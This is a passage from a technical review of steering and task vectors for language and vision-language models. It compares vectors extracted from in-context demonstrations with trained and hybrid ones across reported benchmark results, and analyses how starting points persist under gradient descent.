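Learned selection beat the prompt on every task while using 22.5% less computation, since the model no longer has to process an example. But the advantage on segmentation is doubtful, because the row for separate sets seems to use whichever grouping of tokens worked better on each task. If it used the three groups described above for every task, segmentation would score 0.338, the same as the prompt.

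Removing the grouping, so that a head's output was replaced at all tokens or none, roughly doubled the error on brightening, from 0.458 to 0.942. A head's mean can evidently help at some positions and hurt at others.

In a smaller test on Llama2-7B, learned selection without demonstrations scored 86.3% on naming a landmark's country, 98.3% on the past tense and 95.2% on capital cities. With ten demonstrations instead, the model scored 88.0%, 96.7% and 95.1%. The function vector scored 69.1%, 88.0% and 82.5%, but Hojel and colleagues took those numbers from earlier work. The gap between learned selection and the function vector could come from replacing outputs instead of adding them, as well as from the choice of heads.

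### Results on images with questions

Huang and colleagues call their mean head outputs and selected heads Multimodal Task Vectors. They collect the means from prompts with demonstrations but select the heads on separate examples in the format of the final task, usually zero-shot. This addresses the mismatch that may have hurt the Learnable Task Vector, whose weights were learned on shuffled prompts. The main tests were VizWiz, which contains questions blind people asked about their own photographs, and OK-VQA, whose questions require outside knowledge. Scores are percentage accuracies.

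| Model | VizWiz, zero-shot | 8-shot | Task vectors | OK-VQA, zero-shot | 8-shot | Task vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-VL-7B | 35.2 | 44.3 | **45.6** | 58.6 | 61.5 | **62.0** |
| Idefics2-8B | 31.3 | 43.8 | **52.5** | 52.4 | 52.3 | **53.0** |
| ViLA-1.5-8B | 28.0 | 44.2 | **55.2** | 32.8 | 36.5 | **40.6** |
| MANTIS-LLaMA3-8B | 36.3 | 27.5 | **51.0** | 51.7 | 52.0 | **52.8** |

The gains on VizWiz are large, while three of the four on OK-VQA are small. One possible reason is that the correct response to some VizWiz questions is "unanswerable", and a fixed vector could easily make a model more likely to give that answer. The prompts for every model already mention this option, so this effect is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

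Prompting with eight demonstrations is also a weak baseline for a method that uses 500 examples. On VizWiz, Qwen-VL reaches 46.9% with 16 demonstrations in the prompt and 49.8% with 25, both better than the 45.6% in the table. Task vectors improve when the prompts used to compute the means are longer, reaching 56.4% with 25 demonstrations per prompt, but doubling the number of those prompts lowers the score to 51.4%.

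Averaging over hundreds of demonstrations may not matter. On ViLA-1.5-8B, activations from a single four-shot prompt gave 57.4% on VizWiz, slightly more than the 55.2% from 100 prompts. The choice of heads, which is learned from labelled queries, may account for more of the gain than the compressed demonstrations do.

In two further tests, the models had to choose between two flower or bird species, given one example of each in the prompt. Guessing would give 50% accuracy. Task vectors raised Qwen-VL's accuracy from 55.0% to 78.1% on flowers and from 56.5% to 80.0% on birds. The other models started much higher and gained between 1 and 6 points. None of the test species appeared in the examples used for extraction, so the vectors cannot have supplied knowledge about them. They probably helped the model compare the images or answer in the right format.

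On Qwen-VL, Huang and colleagues also tested the function vector, which scored 36.4% on VizWiz, and the earlier visual method, which scored 37.0%. Both baselines were at a disadvantage, because the visual method had only ten one-shot examples for computing its means and the function vector was inserted into a fixed layer without any tuning. Fine-tuning on the same number of examples reached 62.0% on VizWiz but lowered the OK-VQA score from 58.6% to 25.1%.

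Selected heads transfer between similar tasks. ViLA-1.5-8B scored 38.3% on OK-VQA with heads selected on VizWiz and mean head outputs from OK-VQA, achieving about 70% of the gain it got with heads selected on OK-VQA itself. Park and colleagues also found this transfer in translation tasks.

### Choosing what to insert

Averaging over many prompts may blur together activations that would work better separately. *Where and What Matters* (Ma, Gou et al., 2025) therefore learns which activation to insert into each head. It clusters each head's activations from many prompts and keeps the cluster centres as candidates. It then uses REINFORCE to train a probability for each candidate, this time subtracting the average reward to reduce noise. As in the two earlier methods, the chosen activation replaces the head's own.

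They don't learn the locations by trial and error. A head's score is the average change in its activation when demonstrations are added to a query:

$$\bar\Delta_{\ell j}=\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left\lVert a_{\ell j}(\text{demonstrations}, q_t)-a_{\ell j}(q_t)\right\rVert$$

The highest-scoring heads receive new activations. This ranking uses no answers, so it doesn't separate helpful changes from harmful ones, but it is fast. On VizWiz, finding the locations took 88 seconds, compared with 6,000 for Multimodal Task Vectors.

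Accuracy on VizWiz rose from 45.6% to 58.3% with Qwen-VL and from 52.5% to 60.6% with Idefics2. On the other four datasets, the gains over Multimodal Task Vectors ranged from 0.4 to 4.0 points. Better demonstrations can help about as much on VizWiz, since Huang and colleagues reached 58.1% with their own method by using a selection algorithm to choose them. I2CL, also in the comparison, fell below zero-shot accuracy on all five datasets with Idefics2.

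Other researchers have used the learned zeros and ones for different purposes. *Activation Reward Models for Few-Shot Model Alignment* (2025) selects heads in the same way to turn a few judged examples into a scoring model. The score is the probability that the model answers "Yes" to a question about quality. Ngong, Reza and Near (2026), in *Differentially Private Multimodal In-Context Learning*, add random noise to the means to hide whether a particular example went into them. With a strict privacy setting, VizWiz accuracy was about 50%, compared with 55% without noise and 35% zero-shot, so the means can be fairly inaccurate and still work.

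### Joint search or a ranking

The image experiments give the best evidence for searching over sets of positions. Using the top 25% of positions ranked by causal effect did worse than the ordinary prompt on all four tasks, though the learned method, unlike this ranking, could choose how many positions to use. Another ranking scored positions by how much their activations differ between tasks compared with within a task. Its highest-scoring heads separated the tasks clearly, but replacing the top positions did worse than replacing random ones on all four tasks, so a head can carry information about the task without being a good place to insert it.

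REINFORCE accounts for only part of learned selection's advantage over the causal ranking. The greedy random search also tests whole sets of heads. It draws 100 sets at random, then switches individual heads on or off when that helps. This closes between 61% and 92% of the gap, depending on the task, so most of the benefit seems to come from testing heads together, whatever the search algorithm.

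In Ma and colleagues' results, however, ranking heads did better than the joint search. On VizWiz, their ranking by activation change raised accuracy from 35.2% to 49.2%, and choosing clusters raised it further. The joint search reached 45.6% with the same model and the same number of demonstrations per prompt. But the number of heads strongly affects the result, and accuracy falls sharply above 300 heads. If they chose this number by its VizWiz score, the ranking had an advantage that the joint search lacked. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) compares two rankings, one by average indirect effect and the other by how far a head's activation deviates from its usual value. On Gemma-2-2B, the two selected largely different heads, and neither was consistently better.

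Ma and colleagues also report that repeated runs of sampling-based selection choose different heads, some of which hardly affect the output. Accuracy is much more stable, with Multimodal Task Vectors averaging 45.2% on VizWiz over five random seeds, with a standard deviation of 0.7 points. Many different sets of heads apparently work about equally well, so the selection of a head in one run is weak evidence that it is necessary for the task.

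Much of this noise is avoidable. Rounding Park and colleagues' trained weights also produces a set of heads chosen jointly, without sampling any sets.

A search limited to weights of 0 and 1 cannot amplify a head's output or reverse its sign. In the earlier three-dimensional example, where weights of −1 and 1 missed the target by 0.5, the best choice of zeros and ones adds head 2 alone and misses by 1.12, exactly as much as adding nothing. Learning to choose among clusters gives each head more options, but they all still come from activations on demonstrations. *Two Vectors Replace In-Context Demos* (2026) criticizes this restriction and the computation needed for a new search on every task, and instead trains its vectors directly on the answers.

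## Starting gradient descent from an extracted vector

In the hybrids so far, the contribution from the demonstrations is always a combination of recorded activations, with weights chosen by training. A looser kind of hybrid extracts a vector and then trains every entry of it. Fu and colleagues do this with function vectors for visual relations such as "above" and "holding". The trained vector no longer has to be a sum of head outputs and can reach any value that a freely trained vector can. The demonstrations affect the result only by setting the starting point for gradient descent, so extracting the vector is worth the effort only if the starting point changes the result.

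### A question that the prompt leaves open

The two models, OpenFlamingo-4B and the newer Qwen3-VL-4B, take both images and text as input. Each demonstration contains an image, the name of one object in it, and the name of a second object related to the first in a certain way. Four demonstrations of the same relation come before the query. If they all show "above" and the query is "cup", the model should name whatever is above the cup.

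Each synthetic image contains six objects: a reference object near the centre, one object above it, one below, one on each side, and a distractor. Fu and colleagues made 7,000 of these images from 32 object cutouts. They used 4,000 for extraction, 1,000 for fine-tuning and 1,000 for testing, and the last 1,000 show diagonal relations such as "above left". Another 1,000 images show objects drawn only from ten that were held back from training. The photographs come from GQA, a dataset with labelled relations. Fu and colleagues used 4,226 photographs for seven spatial relations and 1,413 for five relations in which someone acts on an object, such as "riding". They reserved half of each set for testing.

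Neither model does well from demonstrations alone (accuracy in %):

| Images | OpenFlamingo, zero-shot | 4-shot | Qwen3-VL, zero-shot | 4-shot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | 4.8 | 9.7 | 19.5 | 26.8 |
| Photographs, spatial | 11.8 | 19.0 | 21.6 | 31.6 |
| Photographs, actions | 21.8 | 41.1 | 39.9 | 57.7 |

A zero-shot prompt gives only the image and the query object, with no hint of the relation. On a synthetic image, the unmodified model therefore gives the same answer for all four relations, and the answer can be right for at most one of them. If the relations are equally common, no model can average more than 25% this way, and neither can a model with one steering vector shared by all four relations. Only a score well above 25% shows that a method has told the model which relation to use. Qwen3-VL barely passes this limit with four demonstrations, and OpenFlamingo is so far below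 it that it must often fail to name any of the four neighbouring objects. (Photographs are different, because a picture of a person on a horse gives away the relation.)

### Extraction and fine-tuning

The extraction follows the procedure of Todd and colleagues with two changes. It ranks the heads separately for each relation instead of using one set for all tasks. It also corrupts the prompts by choosing answers so that each of the four relations appears once, and the demonstrations therefore don't indicate any single relation. The function vector $v_t$ for relation $t$ uses the ten highest-ranked heads.

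Accuracy was highest with about 6 to 12 heads and declined as more were added, whereas in the original experiments on GPT-J, extra heads mostly stopped helping. The decline is a reason to want better weights than 1 for every head.

Fine-tuning starts from $v_t$ and minimises the same loss as Yang and colleagues' free training, the negative log probability of the right answer to a zero-shot query. The vector enters at the last token of a single layer, layer 19 for the synthetic images and layer 8 for the photographs. The method is a hybrid only because it starts from an extracted vector.

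Training makes ten passes over 1,000 synthetic images or 2,113 photographs. It uses Adam with a learning rate that starts at 0.003 and declines over the run.

### Accuracy before and after fine-tuning

On the synthetic test images, the fine-tuned vectors more than doubled the zero-shot accuracy of both models and beat both four-shot prompting and the extracted vectors. Fine-tuning also improved on the extracted vectors for the relations in the photographs. The most informative results are those for the ten held-out objects (accuracy in %):

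| Model | 4-shot prompting | Extracted vector | Fine-tuned vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenFlamingo | 9.4 | 11.0 | 13.6 |
| Qwen3-VL | 21.3 | 23.3 | 72.2 |

Qwen3-VL's 72.2% is far above 25%, so each of its fine-tuned vectors must carry information about its relation, and that information works for objects not seen in training. The extracted vectors scored 23.3%, which the model could reach by naming any neighbouring object. They may still encode the relation too weakly to change the answer, but nearly all of the useful effect appeared during fine-tuning.

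For OpenFlamingo, all three scores are below 25%. Fine-tuning may only have made the model more likely to name something next to the query object, whatever the relation. Fu and colleagues take both models' results as evidence of relational knowledge that doesn't depend on particular objects, but the OpenFlamingo scores don't establish this.

The comparison with four-shot prompting is also uneven, since fine-tuning used 1,000 labelled images. More seriously, Fu and colleagues report no run that starts from zero or a random vector. Free training from zero might also have reached 72.2% on Qwen3-VL, in which case the extraction would have contributed nothing to the final accuracy.

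### Transfer and new relations

Fu and colleagues also applied OpenFlamingo's vectors from the synthetic images to GQA photographs. They did about as well as vectors extracted from the photographs, and better for some relations. But OpenFlamingo's extracted vectors for the four relations are nearly parallel, with cosine similarities between 0.90 and 0.96, so much of what transfers could be common to all four, such as a tendency to answer with the name of a visible object. Qwen3-VL's vectors differ much more between relations, with cosine similarities from −0.02 to 0.56.

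For relations without a vector of their own, such as "above right", they combine the vectors they have. One example of the new relation determines the weights. If the example pairs the object $x_1$ with the object $y_1$, the model answers the query $x_1$ once with each vector $v_t$ added, and the weight of each vector is its share of the total probability given to $y_1$:

$$w_t=\frac{P(y_1\mid x_1,v_t)}{\sum_{t'}P(y_1\mid x_1,v_{t'})},\qquad v_{\text{new}}=\sum_t w_t v_t$$

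Suppose a lamp is above and to the right of a book. If the model gives "lamp" a probability of 0.30 with the "above" vector, 0.20 with "right" and 0.05 with each of the other two, the weights are 0.50, 0.33, 0.08 and 0.08. The model then receives the combined vector and a new image, without the example.

Unlike the weights of the Learnable Task Vector, these weights require no training. They also can't be negative and always sum to one, so the method can't subtract "left" to strengthen "right", or make the combined vector longer than the longest of the vectors that went into it.

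Qwen3-VL scored 45.1% on the diagonal relations, compared with 28.7% for four-shot prompting. OpenFlamingo rose from 8.1% to 16.8%, which is again too low to show that it used the relation. It is unclear from the description whether the combined vectors were the extracted or the fine-tuned ones. For Qwen3-VL they were probably fine-tuned, since its extracted vectors scored only 23.3% on the relations they came from. Giving all four vectors a weight of 0.25 would be a useful control for whether the example contributes anything.

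### When the starting point survives training

A simple model of the loss shows what can remain of an extracted vector after training. Near a minimum $v^*$, a smooth loss is approximately quadratic:

$$\mathcal L(v)=\mathcal L(v^*)+\tfrac12\,(v-v^*)^\top H\,(v-v^*)$$

The curvature matrix $H$ describes how steeply the loss rises in each direction away from the minimum. Its gradient is $H(v-v^*)$, so a gradient step of size $\eta$ gives

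$$v_{k+1}=v_k-\eta H(v_k-v^*)$$

Subtracting $v^*$ from both sides shows that each step multiplies the distance from the minimum by $I-\eta H$. After $k$ steps,

$$v_k-v^*=(I-\eta H)^k\,(v_0-v^*)$$

After $k$ steps with learning rate $\eta$, the fraction of the initial distance that remains in a direction with curvature $h$ is $(1-\eta h)^k$. With $\eta=0.1$ and 100 steps, less than 0.01% remains where the curvature is 1, about 90% where it is 0.01, and all of it where it is zero. The final vector therefore still depends on the starting point if the loss is flat in some directions, or if training stops before the vector has moved far in directions of low curvature.

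In a two-dimensional example with $H=\mathrm{diag}(1,0)$, the loss depends only on the first coordinate, and every vector of the form $(2,c)$ minimises it. Starting from the extracted vector $(0,3)$, gradient descent moves the first coordinate to 2 and leaves the second unchanged, so it ends at $(2,3)$. Starting from zero, it ends at $(2,0)$. The two endpoints have the same loss, but their cosine similarity is only 0.55. Training added the same vector, $(2,0)$, in both runs.

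At the opposite extreme, the loss has no flat directions at all. *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods*, for example, considers a loss that measures how well $v$ turns activations $h_-$ on negative examples into activations $h_+$ on positive ones. *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods* (2025) proves that the average squared error

$$\mathbb E\,\lVert h_- + v - h_+\rVert^2$$

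has one minimum, at the mean difference $\mathbb E[h_+-h_-]$. The curvature is the same in every direction, so gradient descent arrives there from any start, and a single step with $\eta=0.5$ is enough. For this loss, extraction and free training give the same vector.

A loss on the model's answers can have many flat directions, especially when there are few training examples. If each example supplied one number to predict and the prediction were linear in $v$, $N$ examples could produce curvature in at most $N$ directions, so 100 examples would leave at least 3,996 directions flat for a vector of 4,096 entries. This count is only an illustration, because a language model's answer is not linear in the vector and one example constrains more than one number. But it suggests that an extracted start should help most when examples are scarce. A direction that makes no difference on the training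 examples may matter on new queries, and the trained vector keeps its starting value in that direction. That value could carry useful information from the demonstrations or just noise.

The quadratic model does not hold far from a minimum, and different starts can lead to different minima, some much worse than others. Adam behaves differently from plain gradient descent because it rescales each entry of the gradient separately. If the gradient always points along $(1,2)$, plain gradient descent never moves along the flat direction $(2,-1)$, but Adam's first step is roughly equal in both entries, so it moves a little in that direction.

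### Keeping the vector near its start

Anyone who wants the trained vector to resemble the extracted one can add a penalty on the distance between them:

$$\mathcal L_\lambda(v)=\mathcal L(v)+\frac{\lambda}{2}\,\lVert v-v_0\rVert^2$$

For the quadratic loss, the best value in a direction with curvature $h$ becomes

$$\frac{h\,v^*+\lambda\,v_0}{h+\lambda}$$

a weighted average of the minimum and the extracted vector. In the example with $v_0=(0,3)$ and $\lambda=0.5$, the solution is about $(1.33,3)$. The penalty removes the flat direction, so training now ends there whether it starts from $(0,3)$, from zero or from a random vector. The extracted vector has become part of the loss, and $\lambda$ sets how much accuracy on the training examples one will give up to stay close to it.

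Ordinary weight decay is the same penalty with $v_0$ replaced by zero. It would lead to $(1.33,0)$, removing the extracted vector's components in the directions where they would otherwise have remained.

The loss used by Fu and colleagues has no penalty of this kind, so only the length of training limits how far the vector moves. Adam's steps are rarely larger than the learning rate. If the rate falls from 0.003 to zero over ten passes through 1,000 images, each entry of the vector could therefore move by at most about 0.5 with batches of 32, and by up to 15 with batches of one. It is unclear how large these changes are relative to the extracted vector, because its length is uncertain. The paper's formula sums the ten head outputs, but its text also describes averaging them, which would make the starting vector ten times shorter.

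Early stopping can also keep vectors that start at zero small, so that the model stays close to its unmodified state. *How to get the best and fairest performance out of your ASR* (2026) trains steering vectors for speech recognition from zero for 500 steps, checks them on validation data every 33 steps, and keeps the version with the fewest character errors. The learning rate for one model was 50 times that for another, because the first has much larger activations and small vectors would have had no effect on it. The same number of steps could therefore leave a vector almost unchanged in one model and replace it completely in another.

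### Extracted and zero starts compared

The most direct evidence comes from image generators. Meral, Oktay and colleagues (2026), in *RL Post-Training in Diffusion Transformers Is Activation Steering*, look for constant vectors that give a frozen generator the abilities that reinforcement learning gave another copy of it. They extract the vectors by averaging the differences between the two generators' activations, without using in-context learning. They then train these vectors to reduce the squared difference between the two generators' outputs. For Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, they train 188 vectors with 288,768 entries in total.

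They ran the training from the extracted vectors and from zero. The numbers are gains in reward over the unmodified generator, where the first row uses a model of human preferences and the second measures whether the image contains the requested text. (The untrained figures come from larger test sets than the others.)

| Reward | Extracted, untrained | Trained from extracted | Trained from zero |
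|---|---|---|---|
| Human preference | +0.952 | +1.36 | +1.34 |
| Correct text | +0.074 | +0.324 | +0.317 |

The starting point made almost no difference to the reward. On the text task, however, the two trained vectors had a cosine similarity of only 0.33. The one that started from the extracted vector still had a similarity of 0.97 to its start, and the change training added had a similarity of 0.90 to the vector trained from zero. Much as in the two-dimensional example, training found roughly the same useful change from both starts, and the extracted vector remained as a large addition with little effect on the result.

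In another test that supports this reading, Meral and colleagues took the vectors from their main run on the text task and removed the component along the extracted vectors. What remained still produced 96% of the gain. A trained vector can therefore be almost identical to the extracted vector while nearly all of its effect comes from the small part that differs. If Fu and colleagues had found a high similarity between their vectors before and after fine-tuning, it would not have shown that the extracted part produced the effect.

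For human preference, the extracted vectors already pointed in nearly the right direction but were too short. Scaling them to the length of the trained vectors raised the gain from +0.952 to +1.231 without any training. Their direction affects the loss, so training from zero could find it without starting from the extracted vectors.

The experiments also don't show that an extracted start helps when data is scarce. On the text task, training from zero with only 64 prompts gave +0.318, the same as with 10,000. Training from the extracted vectors with 64 prompts kept 94% of its gain, or about +0.30. But this is a weak test of scarcity, because even the small runs used around 10,000 images made from those prompts, and matching another generator's full output provides far more information than a single right answer.

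Meral and colleagues also trained vectors from zero directly on the reward, without the improved generator as a guide. These vectors gained slightly more than the improved generator on both rewards, so extraction was unnecessary there too. However, training on the reward took 123 and 183 GPU-hours, compared with fewer than ten for matching the generator's outputs.

Each comparison between starts used a single training seed and at most 1,500 updates, and none included a random start. Random vectors of the same lengths as the trained ones lowered the preference score by 4.7 points, but Meral and colleagues did not train them further. In theory, a random start should be worse than starting from zero, because training would remove the noise in steep directions but leave it in shallow or flat ones. If the noise pushed the model far from its normal activations, the quadratic approximation would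 no longer apply.

Gradient descent did not make up for a poor start in a related problem, where the search was over images instead of steering vectors. *Deep Dreams Are Made of This* (2026) looks for images that strongly activate a chosen feature of a diffusion model. For all the features tested, starting from an image already steered towards the feature gave better results than starting from random noise. With one of the paper's two methods, the random starts produced only noise.

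Running the same comparison on visual relations would take little work. Training a vector for Qwen3-VL would start from the extracted vector, zero, a random vector of the same length, or the extracted vector of a different relation, with 10, 100 and 1,000 labelled images for each. If the extracted vector contributes information about its relation, its advantage should be largest with ten images, and starting from a different relation's vector should work less well.

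### The State Vector: refinement without a loss

Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *In-Context Learning State Vector with Inner and Momentum Optimization*, also begin with extracted activations and then "optimise" them, but their method involves no gradient descent. (They are a different group from the Li and colleagues who developed I2CL.)

In a prompt with ten demonstrations, the model has one more completed demonstration to use at each arrow than at the previous one. At the $i$-th arrow, Li and colleagues record the attention outputs of the first $L$ layers and concatenate them into a state vector, $V_i$. To use a state vector on a new prompt, they replace the model's own attention outputs at the last arrow with the recorded ones.

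Without refinement, this is mathematically the same as the task vector of Hendel and colleagues. The arrow token starts with the same embedding in every prompt, and the MLPs depend only on the state at that token, so restoring the attention outputs of the first $L$ layers restores the whole hidden state after layer $L$.

The first refinement, called inner optimisation, averages the states at the last seven arrows. Each state also reflects the particular input just before its arrow, and averaging reduces this noise. It leaves out earlier arrows because the model has had too few examples by then.

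The second refinement treats the change from one arrow to the next as if it were a gradient:

$$E_i=V_i-V_{i-1}$$

A standard momentum rule keeps a running total of these changes and halves the old total at every step:

$$m_i=0.5\,m_{i-1}+E_i,\qquad \hat V=\bar V+m_N$$

where $\bar V$ is the average from the first step. Suppose one entry has the values 4, 6 and 7 at three successive arrows. Their average is about 5.67, the changes are 2 and 1, and the running total is first 2 and then $0.5\times2+1=2$. The refined value is 7.67, which is beyond the last observed value. Momentum thus extrapolates the trend that the demonstrations started, while averaging alone would fall behind it. A two-dimensional plot of the state vectors gives some support for this idea, since they move in a fairly regular way as the number of demonstrations grows.

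Average zero-shot accuracy over 12 tasks was as follows.

| Method | Llama 2 (7B) | GPT-J |
|---|---|---|
| Function vector | 44.7% | 37.4% |
| Task vector | 69.4% | 41.4% |
| State Vector, averaging only | 76.0% | 47.8% |
| State Vector, averaging and momentum | 76.3% | 49.7% |
| Ten demonstrations in the prompt | 83.1% | 73.1% |

Averaging provides most of the improvement over the task vector and makes the result much more reliable. On the task of naming a landmark's country, Llama 2 had a mean score of 57.8% with the task vector, with a standard deviation of 26.3 points across seeds. Averaging raised the mean to 81.0% and cut the standard deviation to 1.7 points. Momentum adds little on Llama 2 and about two points on GPT-J. It brought no improvement on average when applied to task vectors without averaging first.

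For larger sets of examples, Li and colleagues divide them into groups and extract a state vector from each. They then build a new prompt with one example from each group, insert the group's state vector at that example's arrow, and extract a final vector from the whole prompt. With few examples, this method did worse than averaging the group vectors, but it overtook averaging as the number of examples approached 100.

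None of these steps adjusts the vector's entries to minimise a task loss, and Li and colleagues present the method as avoiding additional training. They use accuracy on a development set to choose the layer $L$, and they pick the momentum rate from three values.

The word "optimisation" comes from an analogy. If one leaves out the softmax, the function that makes attention weights positive and sum to one, the attention output takes the form

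$$a\approx\Big(W_0+\sum_i u_i k_i^\top\Big)q$$

where $q$ is the attention query at the last arrow, $u_i$ and $k_i$ are the value and key vectors of the demonstration tokens, and $W_0$ is the contribution of the rest of the prompt. Training a linear layer by gradient descent also adds a sum of such products to its weights, with the layer's errors in place of the $u_i$. In attention, however, the $u_i$ are not errors on anything, so the resemblance does not supply a loss that the differences $E_i$ would reduce.

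The analogy also fails a test that Li and colleagues ran themselves. If the differences behaved like gradients, other standard optimisers should be able to use them too. In a zero-shot comparison where momentum reached 65.2%, Adagrad reached 11.7%, Adam 6.7% and RMSprop 0.8%. All three divide each entry by a measure of its recent size, which probably enlarges small, noisy differences until they swamp the rest. Momentum only adds and subtracts recorded states with fixed weights. In the three-arrow example, the result is

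$$\hat V=\tfrac43 V_3-\tfrac16 V_2-\tfrac16 V_1$$

The State Vector is still an extracted vector, because its weights come from a fixed rule and would be the same for an antonym task as for French translation.

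## How the hybrids compare with unconstrained training

The natural benchmark for a hybrid is a freely trained steering vector, which has the fewest restrictions. Yang and colleagues tested such vectors on Llama-3.1-8B by adding one to the last token at layer 16, halfway up the model. The trained vectors averaged 83.5% accuracy across seven datasets, compared with 37.8% for the task vector and 37.3% for the function vector at the same injection site.

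The share of this gap that a hybrid closes is

$$R=\frac{A_{\text{hybrid}}-A_{\text{extracted}}}{A_{\text{free}}-A_{\text{extracted}}}$$

where each $A$ is an accuracy on the same tasks. A hybrid that scored 70% here would close 71% of the gap between the function vector and free training. Calculating $R$ takes all three accuracies from one experiment, and each of the comparisons below supplies only some of them.

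### One trained vector on seven datasets

The model has to give a country's capital in one dataset, the capitalised first letter of a word in another, and an antonym in a third. The other four are classification tasks: film-review sentiment (SST-2), question type (TREC), and whether one sentence follows from another (SNLI and RTE). Ordinary in-context learning with eight demonstrations scored slightly below 80%, about 4 points lower than a single trained vector.

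The gap is similar on other Llama models (accuracy in %, with the vector at the middle layer):

| Model | Task vector | Function vector | Freely trained vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 38.3 | 51.8 | 82.5 |
| Llama-2-13B | 27.7 | 41.6 | 80.3 |
| Llama-3-8B | 31.7 | 33.3 | 76.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 37.8 | 37.3 | 83.5 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 42.6 | 19.5 | 78.7 |

The freely trained vector outscores the better of the two extracted vectors by 31 to 46 points, but it doesn't always match in-context learning. On Yi-34B, the trained vector and in-context learning both scored about 81%. On Llama-3-70B, the trained vector scored 78.2% against 81.9% for in-context learning, and on Qwen2.5-32B it scored 75.6% against 85.4%.

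Part of the gap probably comes from answer format. The unmodified Llama-3-70B averages only 2.5% on the seven datasets, while random guessing among the permitted labels would average about 21%, even with no right answers on the three word tasks. The unmodified model must therefore usually produce words that are not labels, and a vector that only made it choose a label would raise the average by many points.

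The middle layer is also a poor place to insert an extracted vector. Todd and colleagues inserted theirs about a third of the way up and found that the effect disappeared in late layers. Yang and colleagues tried every layer and found that unconstrained training did better at all of them, with the largest lead in the late layers. The 46-point gap therefore probably overstates the difference at the best layer for extraction. The function vectors also sum 100 heads, about a tenth of the heads in Llama-3.1-8B, whereas Yin and Steinhardt would take the top 2%. Still, Park and colleagues got a similarly low 33.2% from function vectors on 57 tasks with the same model, so poor settings are unlikely to explain the whole gap.

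Park and colleagues' trained head weights scored 13 points above ten-shot prompting on those 57 tasks. On Yang and colleagues' seven datasets, the freely trained vector scored only about 4 points above eight-shot prompting. These results are not enough to rank the two methods, because the tasks differ and the head weights act in every layer, while the freely trained vector acts in only one. But they are a reason not to assume that a hybrid must do worse than unconstrained training.

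### The training budget

Yang and colleagues train each vector for at most ten passes over at most 100 examples, and stop earlier if validation accuracy does not improve for two passes in a row. For antonyms, they draw the examples from 240 training pairs and keep another 160 for validation. For capital cities, their split leaves about 58 countries for training.

Saglam and colleagues used roughly 16,000 times as many prompts to learn one task's head weights, even though they trained far fewer parameters. This weakens the case for restricting a vector to save data, at least when a few dozen to a few hundred labelled examples are available. Yang and colleagues did not vary the number of examples, so their results provide little evidence about training with only ten.

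The short training probably does more than the optimiser's weight decay to keep the vectors small. With a learning rate of 0.001 and a decay of 0.01, weight decay alone would shrink an entry by only 1% over 1,000 steps.

They also compared the vector with two standard fine-tuning methods on SST-2, giving each a similar number of parameters in the first layer. The vector scored 92.9%, LoRA scored 91.6% with twice as many parameters, and prefix tuning, which trains extra keys and values for the attention heads, scored 85.7%. This shows that a vector works well with very few parameters, but it doesn't show that a vector matches LoRA in normal use, where LoRA is applied to every layer.

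### More positions, more layers and prompts with examples

Hybrids such as the Learnable Task Vector and I2CL add something at every layer, so the more relevant comparison is with unconstrained training at several sites. The average accuracies (in %) on Llama-3.1-8B were as follows.

| Where the vectors go | Task vector | Function vector | Freely trained vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last token, layer 16 | 37.8 | 37.3 | 83.5 |
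| Fourth token, layer 16 | 2.2 | 2.7 | 78.4 |
| Last five tokens, layer 16 | 18.0 | 31.9 | 86.4 |
| Last token, every fourth layer | 19.2 | 6.1 | 82.4 |
| Last five tokens, every fourth layer | 18.2 | 0.4 | 51.4 |
| Last token, layer 16, eight demonstrations in the prompt | 56.1 | 74.8 | 84.6 |

Unconstrained training adapts to a change of position that makes the extracted vectors useless. The trained vector also improves accuracy on prompts that already contain demonstrations, while both extracted vectors lower it. On the three largest models, the trained vector raised eight-shot accuracy by 1.6 to 8.4 points.

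Using more layers helps little. Across the eight models Yang and colleagues tested, going from one layer to every fourth layer improved results on four and slightly hurt the other four, for an average gain of about 1 point. An appendix gives 86.4% for every fourth layer instead of 82.4%, but 86.4% is the main table's figure for five tokens at one layer, so it probably comes from the wrong column.

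The fall to 51.4% matters most for the comparison with hybrids. About 40 separate vectors did far worse than one, even though extra vectors cannot raise the lowest achievable training loss, since training could leave them at zero. Yang and colleagues attribute the poor results on the three word tasks to overfitting. For capital cities, that would mean fitting some 160,000 numbers to about 58 countries.

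Overfitting may not fully explain these results. All eight models scored between 45% and 53%, roughly the average they would get if the three word tasks failed almost completely and the four classification tasks stayed near 90%. Prompts for the word tasks contain little more than the word and "Answer:", so the last five tokens include the query. Adding vectors there from the first layer onwards could obscure the word before the model has processed it. Adding them only at layer 16 doesn't cause this damage, perhaps because the last token's representation already contains the necessary information by then.

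Whatever the cause, free training with more parameters can perform much worse than free training with fewer. A hybrid with one weight per head can therefore outperform free training at the same sites in practice, even though free training could in principle learn any fixed vector that the hybrid adds.

### Trained and extracted vectors on 18 models

The largest comparison of trained and extracted vectors is in *On Potentiality and Actuality of Foundation Models* by Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026). They train one vector per layer without constraints and add it to the hidden state of every token, whatever the input. They call this set of vectors a shift adapter. Across nine behaviours and 18 models, the trained vectors averaged 0.68 and the best extracted ones averaged 0.17.

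| Behaviour | Trained | Best extracted |
|---|---|---|
| Answer in bullet points | 0.89 | 0.88 |
| Answer in French | 0.43 | 0.01 |
| Answer as a pirate | 0.29 | −0.05 |
| Answer as a grumpy critic | 0.19 | −0.06 |
| Copy the input | 0.99 | 0.07 |
| Return the last word | 0.85 | 0.01 |
| Copy the input if a condition holds | 0.78 | 0.23 |
| Replace the first letter by a secret cipher | 0.80 | 0.43 |
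| Look up a word in a secret table | 0.86 | 0.04 |

These scores mix three measures, so an average of 0.68 does not mean 68% accuracy. For French, the pirate and the critic, the score is the word overlap between the model's answer and the answer the same model gives when a system prompt asks for the behaviour, minus the unmodified model's overlap with that prompted answer. A model could write good French and still score well below 1 by choosing different words. For bullet points, the score is the increase in the share of answers that a program identifies as bulleted lists. Each of the last five scores is the share of answers that are exactly correct.

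Extracted vectors come close to trained ones only on bullet points. Excluding that behaviour halves the extracted average to 0.09 but lowers the trained average only to 0.65. Bullet points may be easy for extraction because the program accepts any list, so a rough push towards the format is enough.

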